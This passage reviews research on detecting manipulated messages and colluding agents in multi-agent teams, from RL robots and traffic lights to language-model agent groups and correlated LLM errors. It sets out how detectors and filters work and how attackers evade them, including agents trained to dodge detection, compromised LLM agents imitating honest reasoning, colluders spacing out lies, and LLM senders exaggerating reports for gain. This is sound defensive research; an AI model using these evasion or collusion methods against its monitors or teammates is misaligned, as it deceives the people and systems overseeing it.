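A receiver's forecasts get less precise the longer it goes without new information. A manipulator therefore has the most freedom to mislead on a bad connection, where its messages may also be the only ones getting through.

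### Ninety percent packet loss

Hu and colleagues trained their teams with perfect communication and then dropped 90 percent of the packets. In a scenario called "corridor", six agents won 57.9 percent of games when no packets were dropped. When 90 percent were dropped, they won 52.5 percent with Herald, 16.5 percent when each receiver reused the last message it had, and 13.5 percent when receivers left missing messages out. With no communication, they won 6.1 percent. Over five scenarios, teams using Herald kept 92.1 percent of the win rate they had when no packets were dropped.

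The researchers then added three kinds of manipulated message in the corridor scenario. "Flip" changes 10 to 30 of the 33 fields to other legal values. "Replay" delivers the sender's own genuine message from 10 to 30 steps earlier as if it were new. "Grad" changes up to 10 to 30 fields to the values that push the receiver's action furthest from what it would have been. Hu and colleagues describe Grad as an idealised attack because the adversary needs to know the receiver's internal state.

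Without the verifier, Grad did the most damage and Replay the least. Even the mildest version of Grad, at the lowest attack rate, significantly reduced the win rate from the 52.5 percent Herald achieved with no attack. The verifier generally restored the team's performance, including at attack rates higher than those in its training and when an adversary hijacked whole agents. However, Hu and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each kind of manipulation and tested each one only on that kind.

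The exception was Flip with only 10 altered fields. Under this attack, the team could win more games without the verifier than with it, and could even win more than with no attack. The injected messages still had 23 correct fields out of 33 and always arrived, whereas nine out of ten honest messages did not, so the adversary was in effect giving the team extra information. Altering 20 fields also became less harmful when the adversary did it very often.

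The verifier classified messages by whether somebody had altered them, as it was trained to do, but the receiver needed a test of whether a message was better than the predictor's guess. Under heavy packet loss, a message that is two-thirds right can be much better than that guess.

Manipulated messages were also very common in these tests. At the lowest attack rate, each link delivered an honest message 10 percent of the time and a manipulated one equally often, so half of the messages that arrived were manipulated. At the highest rate, 90 percent were manipulated. The win rates therefore can't show how many honest messages the filter would discard if manipulation were rare.

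### Forecasting actions

A receiver can also predict its teammates' next actions from its own observations, as each agent does in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025). An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that choose from a short list of actions. The newer method handles continuous actions, such as speeds and forces, by predicting the centre and width of a bell curve of likely actions.

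The score for an action is the logarithm of its forecast density divided by the highest density on the curve. In one dimension, this is −½ times the squared number of standard deviations between the action and the forecast. If the forecast speed is 1.0 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, a robot that drives at 1.3 is three standard deviations off and scores −4.5. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same speed scores −0.5. Kazari and colleagues prove that a robot that behaves as forecast scores −*d*/2 on average for an action with *d* dimensions, however wide or narrow the forecast, so −0.5 is the average in this one-dimensional example.

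Since the normal average never changes, the detector can check for a shift away from it. It keeps a running total that rises when scores are worse than average, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A small deduction at each step pulls the total back towards zero but never below it, so an agent can't use a long record of good behaviour to offset bad scores later. A second total rises when an agent follows the forecast too closely, which could expose an attacker that always takes the most predictable action to look normal.

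Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated games. The table gives the results for two of them, a game in which ten pistons move a ball and a pursuit game:

| Behaviour of the compromised agent | Piston game: team reward | Piston game: AUC | Pursuit game: team reward | Pursuit game: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 228.6 | – | 37.6 | – |
| Trained to do the most harm | 83.1 | 0.999 | 26.7 | 0.995 |
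| Trained to do harm and avoid detection | 139.3 | 0.876 | 30.1 | 0.912 |
| Random actions | 202.1 | 0.997 | 30.4 | 0.677 |
| Normal actions, slightly altered | 215.1 | 0.581 | 34.7 | 0.884 |

The most harmful attacker was nearly always detectable. In the piston game, an attacker designed to avoid the detector was noticeably harder to catch but still did about 61 percent as much damage.

The pursuit game doesn't fully support Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. Random actions reduced the team's reward by 7.2 points, about a fifth of the total, and the detector often missed them. The attacker that tried to avoid detection reduced the reward by almost the same amount, 7.5 points, and was much easier to detect. An action can be harmful without being unusual, and in the piston game, random actions were very unusual but did rather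 little harm.

### Robots that take over a region

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studies robots that spread out to watch over an area. Each robot broadcasts its position every three seconds and moves towards the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. An antagonist that wants a spot to itself can drive there and report its position truthfully. The other robots will then keep away, so the antagonist can manipulate them with true messages.

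A neural network predicts each robot's next move from the positions of the other robots and the borders of the area. Its training data came from 350 simulated runs with only normal robots, so nobody had to guess how an antagonist would behave. Wenger and colleagues then compared three ways of using the predictions to judge whether a robot is an antagonist.

The simplest rule flags a robot after one sufficiently improbable move, but over time it flags too many normal robots. If 5 percent of a normal robot's moves are that improbable, and the moves are independent, the robot has a 64 percent chance of making at least one in 20 moves. Another rule counts the improbable moves and flags the robot if a normal one would be unlikely to make that many. The best rule overall averaged the logarithm of the forecast density over all the robot's moves. In simulation, it caught at least 80 percent of each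 kind of antagonist and flagged fewer than 5 percent of normal robots. Tests with real robots gave similar results, although the detector caught slightly fewer antagonists.

The test data contained over 50 normal robots for every antagonist, so if a detector flagged 80 percent of the antagonists and 5 percent of the normal robots, fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

One kind of antagonist did send false messages. It drove straight to its target while broadcasting the positions a normal robot would have had, and broadcast its true position only on arrival. To the other robots, this looked like a series of ordinary moves and then one long jump. The counting rule mostly missed it because only one move was improbable. Averaging caught it in simulation because the logarithm of a tiny density is a very large negative number, which pulls down the average. In the smaller area that Wenger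 and colleagues used for the real robots, the jump was shorter and averaging sometimes missed it. An honest robot that corrects a bad position estimate would also appear to jump.

Averaging lets later normal moves offset earlier suspicious ones, a weakness that the running total of Kazari and colleagues avoids. The detector flagged one antagonist for moving aggressively at the start, but stopped flagging it after enough normal moves brought its average back up.

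### Traffic lights

BARD-MARL, the traffic-light detector that Murimi published in June 2026, examines an agent's whole record instead of scoring one step at a time. It uses evidence from both behaviour and communication. The behavioural evidence is a graph of what each light does. Murimi sorts traffic situations into eight types, and each point in the graph combines one type with an action. Arrows show how often the light moves from one point to another. A light stuck on one phase has a small, simple graph. The communication evidence comes from the lights' trained policy, which assigns a probability to using each link with a neighbour. The detector measures how far these probabilities are from a default of 0.2.

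BARD-MARL has no separate forecast of normal behaviour. An algorithm called Isolation Forest looks for lights whose features make them easy to separate from the rest, so the other lights in the same run provide the standard. The table gives the average AUC when 10, 20 or 30 percent of the lights are compromised:

| Attack | 25 lights: behaviour | 25 lights: communication | 25 lights: both | 100 lights: behaviour | 100 lights: communication | 100 lights: both |
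|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted queue readings | 0.589 | 0.719 | 0.636 | 0.503 | 0.331 | 0.571 |
| Random sensor noise | 0.541 | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.524 | 0.348 | 0.541 |
| One fixed phase | 0.584 | 0.289 | 0.592 | 0.895 | 0.340 | 0.905 |
| Coordinated phases | 0.602 | 0.324 | 0.607 | 0.880 | 0.341 | 0.889 |

On the large grid, the behavioural evidence works well for finding lights that stick to one phase or coordinate on one. Sensor noise is nearly undetectable on the small grid, where flagging lights at random scored 0.523. Noise changes the readings a light receives but apparently has little effect on its pattern of actions.

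Several of the AUCs for the communication scores are well below 0.5, so in those cases the compromised lights usually looked less suspicious than the honest ones. Reversing the scores on the small grid would raise the AUC for a fixed phase from 0.289 to 0.711 but lower the AUC for inverted readings from 0.719 to 0.281. A receiver would therefore have to know the kind of attack before it could interpret the evidence.

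When the coordinated attack compromised 10 percent of the lights on the small grid, the behavioural evidence had an AUC of 0.917, but only about half of the flagged lights were actually compromised.

Murimi also tried cutting the communication links of flagged lights. The cuts did not meet the success criteria set in advance, and in one condition with random noise they did statistically significant harm. This isn't surprising, since a detector that is close to guessing will mostly cut off honest lights. Wenger and colleagues show a more encouraging case, in which the other robots ignored the position of a flagged antagonist and one of them moved in to cover its target. The comparison is a little unfair, because that was a single illustrated run in which the flag was correct.

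### When the victim looks guilty

An agent that believes a false message may behave more strangely than the agent that sent it. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked one agent in a team and recorded which agent their detector flagged first. In one run, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the detector first flagged agent 1, which they had not attacked, at step 7. Agent 3's disturbance was small, and agent 1 was particularly sensitive to it.

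Across two environments and two learning methods, the first agent flagged was the true source in 84.0 to 99.1 percent of episodes. Shefin and colleagues then traced the disturbance backwards using the networks that estimate each agent's future reward. These networks show how strongly that reward depends on a teammate's actions, and whether a small change in those actions has a growing effect. The procedure moves from the flagged agent to the teammate with the strongest growing influence on it, and repeats this until it finds no stronger source. It corrected between 40 and 71 percent of the cases in which an affected agent had been flagged before the true source, which raised overall accuracy to between 88.2 and 99.4 percent.

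The method assumes that each failure has a single source, and it needs access to those reward-estimating networks. A receiver that sees only its teammates' behavior can't count on a single source and has no access to the networks, and it may exclude the agent that was deceived.

### Forecasts and honest errors

None of these experiments measures how well a forecast separates error from manipulation. In Hu and colleagues' tests, an honest message either arrives intact or doesn't arrive, so the verifier never receives an honest message with wrong contents. Kazari and colleagues count random actions as an attack, much as Murimi counts sensor noise as one.

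Some attacks look like honest errors. A replayed message has the same contents as an honest message that the network delivered late. Herald's honest messages are never late, so the verifier for replays could learn to treat old contents as a sign of attack. On a network with delays, it would presumably reject late honest messages too. A traffic light with a broken relay may stay on one phase, which is also the effect of the attack that BARD-MARL detects best.

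Comparing messages with forecasts can also mislead the receiver. An honest robot whose lens has just become dirty will suddenly send reports that differ from the receiver's forecasts. A manipulator that has misreported its position from the start, or that shifts its reports by a few centimetres at a time, may never send a report that differs noticeably, because the receiver bases each forecast partly on the messages it has already accepted. Hu and colleagues tested three manipulations, none of which was designed to stay close to the verifier's forecast.

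The messages a receiver most needs are also often surprising. If a shelf collapses and blocks a corridor, the first report of it will contradict what the receiver expected. The report is useful because the receiver could not have predicted it. Herald's check against teammates' messages can help when several robots have seen the collapse, but not when only one has.

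## Comparing a sender with other senders

When several robots report on the same corridor, the receiver can compare their reports even if it never learns whether the corridor was blocked. Honest robots will mostly agree because they are looking at the same thing. When they are wrong, they are usually wrong at different times, since one robot's dirty lens has nothing to do with another's delayed message. Their errors are then independent given the truth, meaning that once we know the right answer, a mistake by one robot doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Manipulators who work together, however, tend to be wrong about the same things at the same time.

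### Five robots

Suppose robots A to E answer yes-or-no questions about corridors. A, B and C are honest, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. D and E have agreed to give false answers to the same tenth of the questions. They answer the rest honestly and have better sensors, so each makes an independent error on only one in nine of those. D and E each have a total error rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so counting either one's errors won't distinguish it from an honest robot.

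Counting joint errors will. Two honest robots are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of questions, while D and E are both wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81, or about 11 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula for two senders with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

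For two honest robots ρ is zero, and for D and E it is 0.44.

The receiver can notice this without knowing any of the right answers. Two honest robots agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of questions. An honest robot agrees with D or with E just as often, but D and E agree with each other on 82 percent. Over 100 questions, a pair with independent errors agrees about 68 times, give or take 5, so 82 agreements would stand out.

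The other agreements rule out greater accuracy as the reason D and E agree more often. If each sender's accuracy is ½ + *x*, senders *i* and *j* agree with probability ½ + 2*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. The three pairs among A, B and C each agree 68 percent of the time, which gives *x* = 0.3 for all three. D and E's rates of agreement with A give them the same value, so they should agree with each other only 68 percent of the time. Agreement rates can't show whether the robots are right 80 percent of the time or only 20 percent, because changing the sign of every *x* leaves the rates the same.

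The joint lies do far more harm than one would expect from the robots' error rates. If the five robots erred independently, their majority vote would be right 94 percent of the time. When D and E lie together, the vote is right only if A, B and C are all right, which happens 51 percent of the time.

### Honest labellers and adversaries

Research on crowdsourcing, in which many people label the same data, explicitly distinguishes honest errors from coordinated ones. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard model to Dawid and Skene's work in the late 1970s. The model gives each labeller a table of error probabilities, called a confusion matrix, with an entry for each combination of answer and truth. For example, a robot with a scratched lens might report a clear corridor as blocked 30 percent of the time but a blocked one as clear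 only 5 percent. The model assumes that the matrices stay constant and that labellers' errors are independent given the truth.

If the receiver knows the matrices, it can weight the votes. On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally likely, a labeller who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so it takes four of the weaker labellers to outvote the stronger one. If the receiver doesn't know the matrices, it can use Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which can start from a simple majority vote and estimate each labeller's matrix as if the vote were correct. The algorithm then uses the matrices to improve the estimated answers, and repeats both steps with the new answers.

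Traganitis and Giannakis define an adversary as a labeller who departs from this model. An honest labeller may be quite inaccurate, as long as its errors are independent and it does better than guessing. Adversaries may do anything, including coordinate, except base their answers on those of the honest labellers. A lone manipulator who lies at random could therefore pass as honest, because it too has a confusion matrix.

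Their method looks for adversaries in the table of how often each pair of labellers agrees. With *K* possible answers, each labeller's confusion matrix has *K*² entries. The rate at which two honest labellers agree is the sum of the products of their matching entries, weighted by how common each true answer is. Honest labellers' agreement rates therefore follow a pattern with at most *K*² dimensions, however many labellers there are. Agreement rates among colluding adversaries need not fit that pattern. The method tries to reconstruct each labeller's agreement rates from other labellers' rates, and uses the results to divide the labellers into two groups.

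This doesn't show which group is honest. The receiver has to assume that most labellers are honest, or know one labeller it can trust. The method also needs more than *K*² honest labellers, which means at least five for yes-or-no questions and ten for questions with three answers. Three were enough in the robot example because each robot was equally accurate on both answers, which left one unknown per robot instead of two. If the receiver has a trusted labeller and enough honest ones, the adversaries can in principle outnumber the honest labellers.

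In simulations with 60 labellers and three possible answers, the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on a chosen share of the items. If they answered the other items correctly, the method detected them almost perfectly. If they made ordinary errors on the other items, as D and E do, the method detected them only when there were many adversaries or they corrupted many items. When they corrupted few items, it put all the labellers in one group and found no adversaries. Colluders can therefore hide joint lies more easily by telling fewer of them, much as a single sender can hide occasional lies among its honest errors.

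### When most senders are dishonest

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) dropped the assumption of an honest majority. In its setting, people rate items, and the receiver wants to pick out the best ones. A fraction α of the raters are reliable and make independent errors. The rest can collude, and they know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The receiver also rates a few items itself.

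Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they should form a group containing at least a fraction α of all raters. At most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, for example, the receiver has at most five groups to consider. It compares each group's choices with its own ratings of a few random items and keeps the group that matches best. Two raters will seldom have rated the same item, so the algorithm has to find the groups from the whole table of ratings instead of comparing raters in pairs.

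The number of items the receiver must rate itself depends mainly on how much quality it is willing to lose, and doesn't grow with the number of raters. Halving the acceptable loss roughly quadruples the receiver's workload and raises the bound on the other raters' workload by a factor of 16.

When reliable raters are in the minority, the receiver has to do some checking itself. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that adversaries could behave exactly like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, so that they praise item 7 whenever a reliable rater would praise item 3. Every statistic within the false group then matches the same statistic within the reliable group. A receiver of corridor reports could tell the two groups apart by driving down a few corridors itself.

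### Messages from nearby robots

Nearby robots should send related, though not identical, messages. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses this idea to filter latent messages. Each robot's neural network compresses its observations into a list of numbers, with a standard deviation for each. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of quantities that vary from place to place, learns how messages from two robots should be correlated given their relative positions.

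The receiver then considers whether each message is truthful, a plausible lie or an implausible lie. A truthful message should match the neighbours' messages in the way the robots' positions imply. A plausible lie describes a scene that a robot could encounter somewhere, but is unrelated to what the neighbours see. An implausible lie can contain anything. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the sender is truthful, and multiplies the message's influence by this probability, which serves as a confidence weight.

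Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter on four types of non-cooperative agent, defined by what they know. A faulty agent isn't pursuing any goal. A naive agent manipulates without taking account of any filter. A cautious agent knows there may be a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range, and an omniscient agent knows the filter exactly and optimises against it. In one experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of an image and exchanged messages to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. Their accuracy was as follows:

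| Non-cooperative agent | No filter | Confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| Faulty | 0.742 | 0.746 |
| Naive | 0.502 | 0.752 |
| Cautious | 0.549 | 0.735 |
| Omniscient | – | 0.635 |

Comparing neighbours helped against the cautious agent. A simpler filter that judged each message by itself gave an accuracy of 0.540 against this agent, no better than having no filter.

The researchers also used the coverage task from Blumenkamp and Prorok's study of selfish agents. A naive selfish agent covered 4.3 times as much ground as the average cooperative agent without the filter, and 0.82 times as much with it. A selfish agent trained against the filter still covered 2.4 times as much. The researchers also tried taking the median of the neighbours' messages, but this reduced the early coverage of an entirely honest team by almost 30 percent because it discarded most of the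 useful messages.

The filter reliably gave low weights to both faulty and cautious agents, so it is good at detecting messages that don't fit but can't show why they don't. It also depends on an assumed maximum number of bad senders. With three cautious agents in a team of eight, accuracy was 0.707 when the filter allowed for three bad senders and 0.536 when it allowed for two. Finally, the filter assumes that liars act independently, so if two robots send matching false messages, each will make the other look more truthful.

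A capable adversary can imitate honest messages as closely as it needs to, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest judging a filter by the most damage an attack can do while getting past it.

### Teams of language models

Language-model agents that discuss the same question should also produce related messages. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect compromised agents without any examples of real attacks. A standard text encoder turns each agent's reply into a vector that represents its meaning, and a neural network combines this vector with the average vector of the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team. The training data contain only normal conversations, so the method simulates attacks by shifting some of the vectors in random directions. The network learns to place normal agents close together and altered ones further away. The system then gives higher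 suspicion scores to agents that are less like the rest of the team, and cuts the links of those with the highest scores.

In the main tests, attackers compromised three GPT-4o-mini agents through their prompts, tools or memories, and BlindGuard flagged three agents. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across six sets of attacks and four ways of linking the agents. In teams where one central agent was linked to all the others, BlindGuard reduced the success rate of prompt attacks on common-sense questions from 50 to 22 percent after three rounds.

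G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, had an AUC of at least 0.94 in the same tests. But when Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard's stayed between 0.73 and 0.79. *SAIGuard* (2026), a later defence, uses both as baselines.

Simple resemblance accounts for much of this performance. Comparing the raw text vectors without the trained network gave an AUC of 0.66 to 0.78 on the prompt attacks, and in one arrangement of agents it did slightly better than BlindGuard.

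Miao and colleagues also tested two ways of evading the detector. In the first, a compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. BlindGuard still cut the attack's success rate from 36 to 17 percent in the team with a central agent. In the second, the attackers gave compromised agents the right answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC against this attack was between 0.76 and 0.84. The attack was fairly crude, and Miao and colleagues leave more carefully disguised ones to future work.

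The published failures are probably more informative than these averages. In one example, agents had to estimate how likely it was that a pupil named Marcus would have to hand in his homework, given the chances of a substitute teacher and an extension. Some compromised agents stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, for example that substitutes often collect homework anyway. Their messages resembled everyone else's, and BlindGuard missed them. An honest agent could also look suspicious because it laid out its calculation differently or added an assumption of its own, such as a 50 percent chance that the substitute would collect the homework.

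In another case, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the centre of a team. Cutting that agent's links stopped an attack from spreading, because everything had to pass through the centre, but the team also lost its most important honest member.

BlindGuard barely changed the team's accuracy on questions with no attack, and the largest drop was from 90.0 to 88.3 percent. Miao and colleagues conclude that it is safe to use on normal teams. But any agent could answer these common-sense questions, so removing a few honest agents would hardly matter. Removing an honest agent could matter a great deal if it were the only one that had read a particular document.

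### A change test with one bad sensor

Sometimes the receiver only wants to know whether something in the world has changed, and doesn't need to identify a dishonest sender. Bayraktar and Lai analyse a case in which *N* sensors pick up random noise that starts drifting upwards at a rate μ when the change occurs. The standard test, known as CUSUM, combines the evidence from all the sensors in a running total like the one Kazari and colleagues use, with an alarm threshold of ν. If every sensor is honest, then

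average time to a false alarm = 2(e^ν − ν − 1)/(*N*μ²),

average detection delay = 2(e^−ν + ν − 1)/(*N*μ²).

As the threshold rises, the time between false alarms grows exponentially and the detection delay grows linearly, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. With five sensors, μ = 1 and a threshold of 7, the test gives a false alarm about every 435 units of time and detects a real change after about 2.4 units.

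A compromised sensor can ruin this by sending a signal that drifts upwards at *N* times the usual rate when nothing has happened. The total then rises as fast as it would after a real change, and the first false alarm comes after about 2.4 units. Raising the threshold helps little, because the time to a false alarm now grows only in proportion to it. To get back to one false alarm every 435 units, the receiver would need a threshold of about 1,090, and it would then take at least 167 units to detect a real change.

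In Bayraktar and Lai's solution, each sensor runs its own test and sends a single bit when it detects a change. The control centre ignores the first alarm and acts on the second. A compromised sensor can't trigger a false alarm unless an honest sensor also makes a mistake, and if it stays silent, two honest sensors can still raise the alarm. The delay is logarithmic again. In the example, it would be at most about 23 units. This is roughly ten times the pooled test's delay when all sensors are honest, but much shorter than its delay under attack.

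If up to *m* sensors may be compromised, the centre can wait for *m* + 1 alarms, as long as *m* is less than half the total. Bayraktar and Lai also describe a faster version for a single compromised sensor, which pools the signals within each of three groups and waits for two groups to raise an alarm. In this version, the sensors have to send the centre their full signals instead of one bit each.

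This scheme works equally well for a broken sensor and a hostile one. But it assumes that honest sensors give false alarms independently, so fog that affects two of them could produce both alarms the scheme requires.

### Colluders who take turns

D and E could avoid their suspicious agreement by lying on different questions. They would then agree on about 66 percent of questions, so close to the normal 68 percent that the receiver would need thousands of questions to notice. But each lie would have less support, so a majority vote would be right 85 percent of the time on the questions where one of them lies, compared with 51 percent when they lie together. Checking for joint errors therefore reduces the harm from collusion even if it detects no collusion.

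Colluders with a majority don't need to take turns. If three of the five robots always tell the same lie, they will win any ordinary vote, including most votes over subsets of the messages, and an outlier detector will flag the two honest robots.

### The lone honest witness

An honest sender can look like an outlier because it has information the others lack. This is also a problem for Herald's check against teammates' messages. Suppose four robots report that a corridor is clear, and a fifth, which has just driven past, reports that a collapsed shelf is blocking it. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and each robot is independently right 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1 that the corridor is clear. But if the four are all using the same old map, their reports count as one, and the odds are even.

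If the old map repeatedly misleads the other four robots, Dawid and Skene's algorithm will probably rate the fifth as unreliable and give its next report less weight. The receiver could reduce this risk by recording where each robot got its information and counting reports from the same source only once.

### Shared sensor faults

In the example of five robots, D and E lied together on a tenth of the questions. Suppose instead that they are honest but use the same model of camera, and glare from a low sun makes them both answer wrongly on a tenth of the questions. Every number in the example stays the same, so the receiver can't tell this fault from collusion by comparing answers. It would have to record something else, such as the time of day. If the extra agreement disappears when the sun is high, glare is a better explanation than collusion.

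The independence assumption needs to hold given both the truth and the conditions under which the senders observed it. Designers can make the assumption more realistic by using different types of sensor, since glare that blinds a camera may not affect a laser rangefinder.

### Agents that share a model

Language models pose the most serious challenge to the independence assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models in general. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.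 A test for collusion would almost certainly flag this pair, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a legal benchmark. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found overlapping errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

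Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a group provides. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, with an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth only 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

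These figures make it harder to tell whether D and E are colluding in the robot example. Their error correlation is 0.44, and about 100 questions are enough to distinguish that from zero. But among Kohli's judges, which had no reason to collude, the correlation between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. An honest pair with the robots' error rate and a correlation of 0.391 would agree on 80.5 percent of questions, while D and E agree on 82.2 percent. Telling these rates apart with the same confidence would take about 4,800 questions, and the receiver would first need to know what correlation to expect from honest agents.

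Better statistical methods recover only part of the loss. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the judges' actual performance and that of independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which share much of their training data. A method that assumes independence counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and chooses the wrong answer, even when given each judge's exact error rates. A method that models the dependence chooses the right answer, but it has to estimate which judges depend on one another.

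Mixing models from different developers may help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read 15 models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. How often both models err depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors.

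Gorbett and colleagues also prove that unlabelled verdicts can't show how often two models make a consistent mistake together, because the verdicts look the same as when both models are right. Contradictions are easier to detect. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", we can tell that they share at least one error without knowing any arithmetic. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted in their ordinary answers was typically false, but such contradictions could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11 percent. The check is also poorly suited to catching colluders, who can agree on a consistent story in advance. If two agents contradict themselves in the same way, honest confusion is probably the better explanation.

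## Asking whom the errors serve

An honest robot with a faulty camera will sometimes report a clear corridor as blocked and sometimes the reverse. A robot trying to keep the corridor for itself benefits only from the first mistake. If the receiver can work out who gained from each error, it has more direct evidence of intent than an unusual message or a suspicious agreement provides.

### Which way the errors lean

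In the earlier example of two senders that were both right 80 percent of the time, the receiver saw evidence of manipulation only when it recorded how important each question was, because the manipulator gained from wrong answers to important questions.

The receiver can turn this into a measure of its own losses. Suppose it loses 10 units from a wrong answer to an important question and 1 unit from a wrong answer to a routine one. The honest sender's errors fall on important questions in proportion to how common they are, which is 20 percent of the time, so the receiver loses an average of 2.8 units per error. The manipulator makes 60 percent of its errors on important questions, which raises the average loss to 6.4 units. The receiver can calculate both figures without knowing what the sender wants.

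The direction of the errors can also distinguish the two senders that could not be told apart in that example, a subtle manipulator and an honest sender that found important questions harder. Suppose the honest sender's errors help and hurt it equally often, while nine out of ten of the manipulator's errors help it. An error that helps the sender has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one that hurts it has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The manipulator's errors provide about 0.37 nats of evidence each on average, so with the thresholds used before, Wald's test would need about 11 errors, or 57 messages.

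Errors that favor the sender can still be honest. If a robot's camera mistakes shadows for boxes, the robot will falsely report blocked corridors, which helps it when it wants to use them. But the camera makes the same mistakes when the robot has no use for the corridor. The receiver should therefore compare the errors the sender makes when it has something to gain with those it makes when it doesn't.

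Language models can show this kind of lean clearly. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by *b*. The models mostly reported the exact number plus *b*, whereas in the equilibrium the sender reveals only a range. When *b* was zero, they gave the true number every time, and when it was 0.01, 99.5 percent of their reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01. The error changed with the stake, which a badly calibrated sensor's error would not do.

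This exaggeration gained the models nothing, because a receiver that knows *b* can subtract it. The receiver can also learn *b* from past results. If a sender's honest errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average exaggeration of 0.04 equals two standard errors after 25 messages.

Future senders' messages may be harder to interpret. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. But when told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. These models could send strategically vague messages but mostly didn't until prompted.

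### How hard a sender pulls

A receiver can also measure how much each sender changes its behaviour. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained a receiver to act on random subsets of its messages, mainly so it could take a vote among the resulting actions. They also suggested using the subsets to find hacked senders, on the theory that their messages would push the receiver far from a sensible action.

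To test a sender, the receiver works out what it would do if it heard only subsets containing that sender's message. In the experiment, each subset held a single message, so every sender *j* had one corresponding action *a*ⱼ. The sender's action bias is the distance between that action and the median of all of them:

βⱼ = ‖*a*ⱼ − median(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)‖₁,

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension of the action, such as sideways and forward acceleration. Sun and colleagues ran two hacked agents alongside six honest ones for twenty episodes and averaged each agent's bias. The two hacked agents had the largest biases. This was a small demonstration in an appendix, and they did not claim that the test would always work.

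The test can fail to distinguish an honest sender with rare, important news from a manipulator. Suppose eight robots advise a ninth on how fast to drive. Seven have noticed nothing unusual, and any one of their messages alone would lead the receiver to drive at 1 metre per second. The eighth has just seen a shelf collapse, and its message alone would make the receiver stop. The median speed is 1 metre per second, so the eighth robot has an action bias of 1 and the others have a bias of 0. A manipulator that invented a collapsed shelf would also have a bias of 1.

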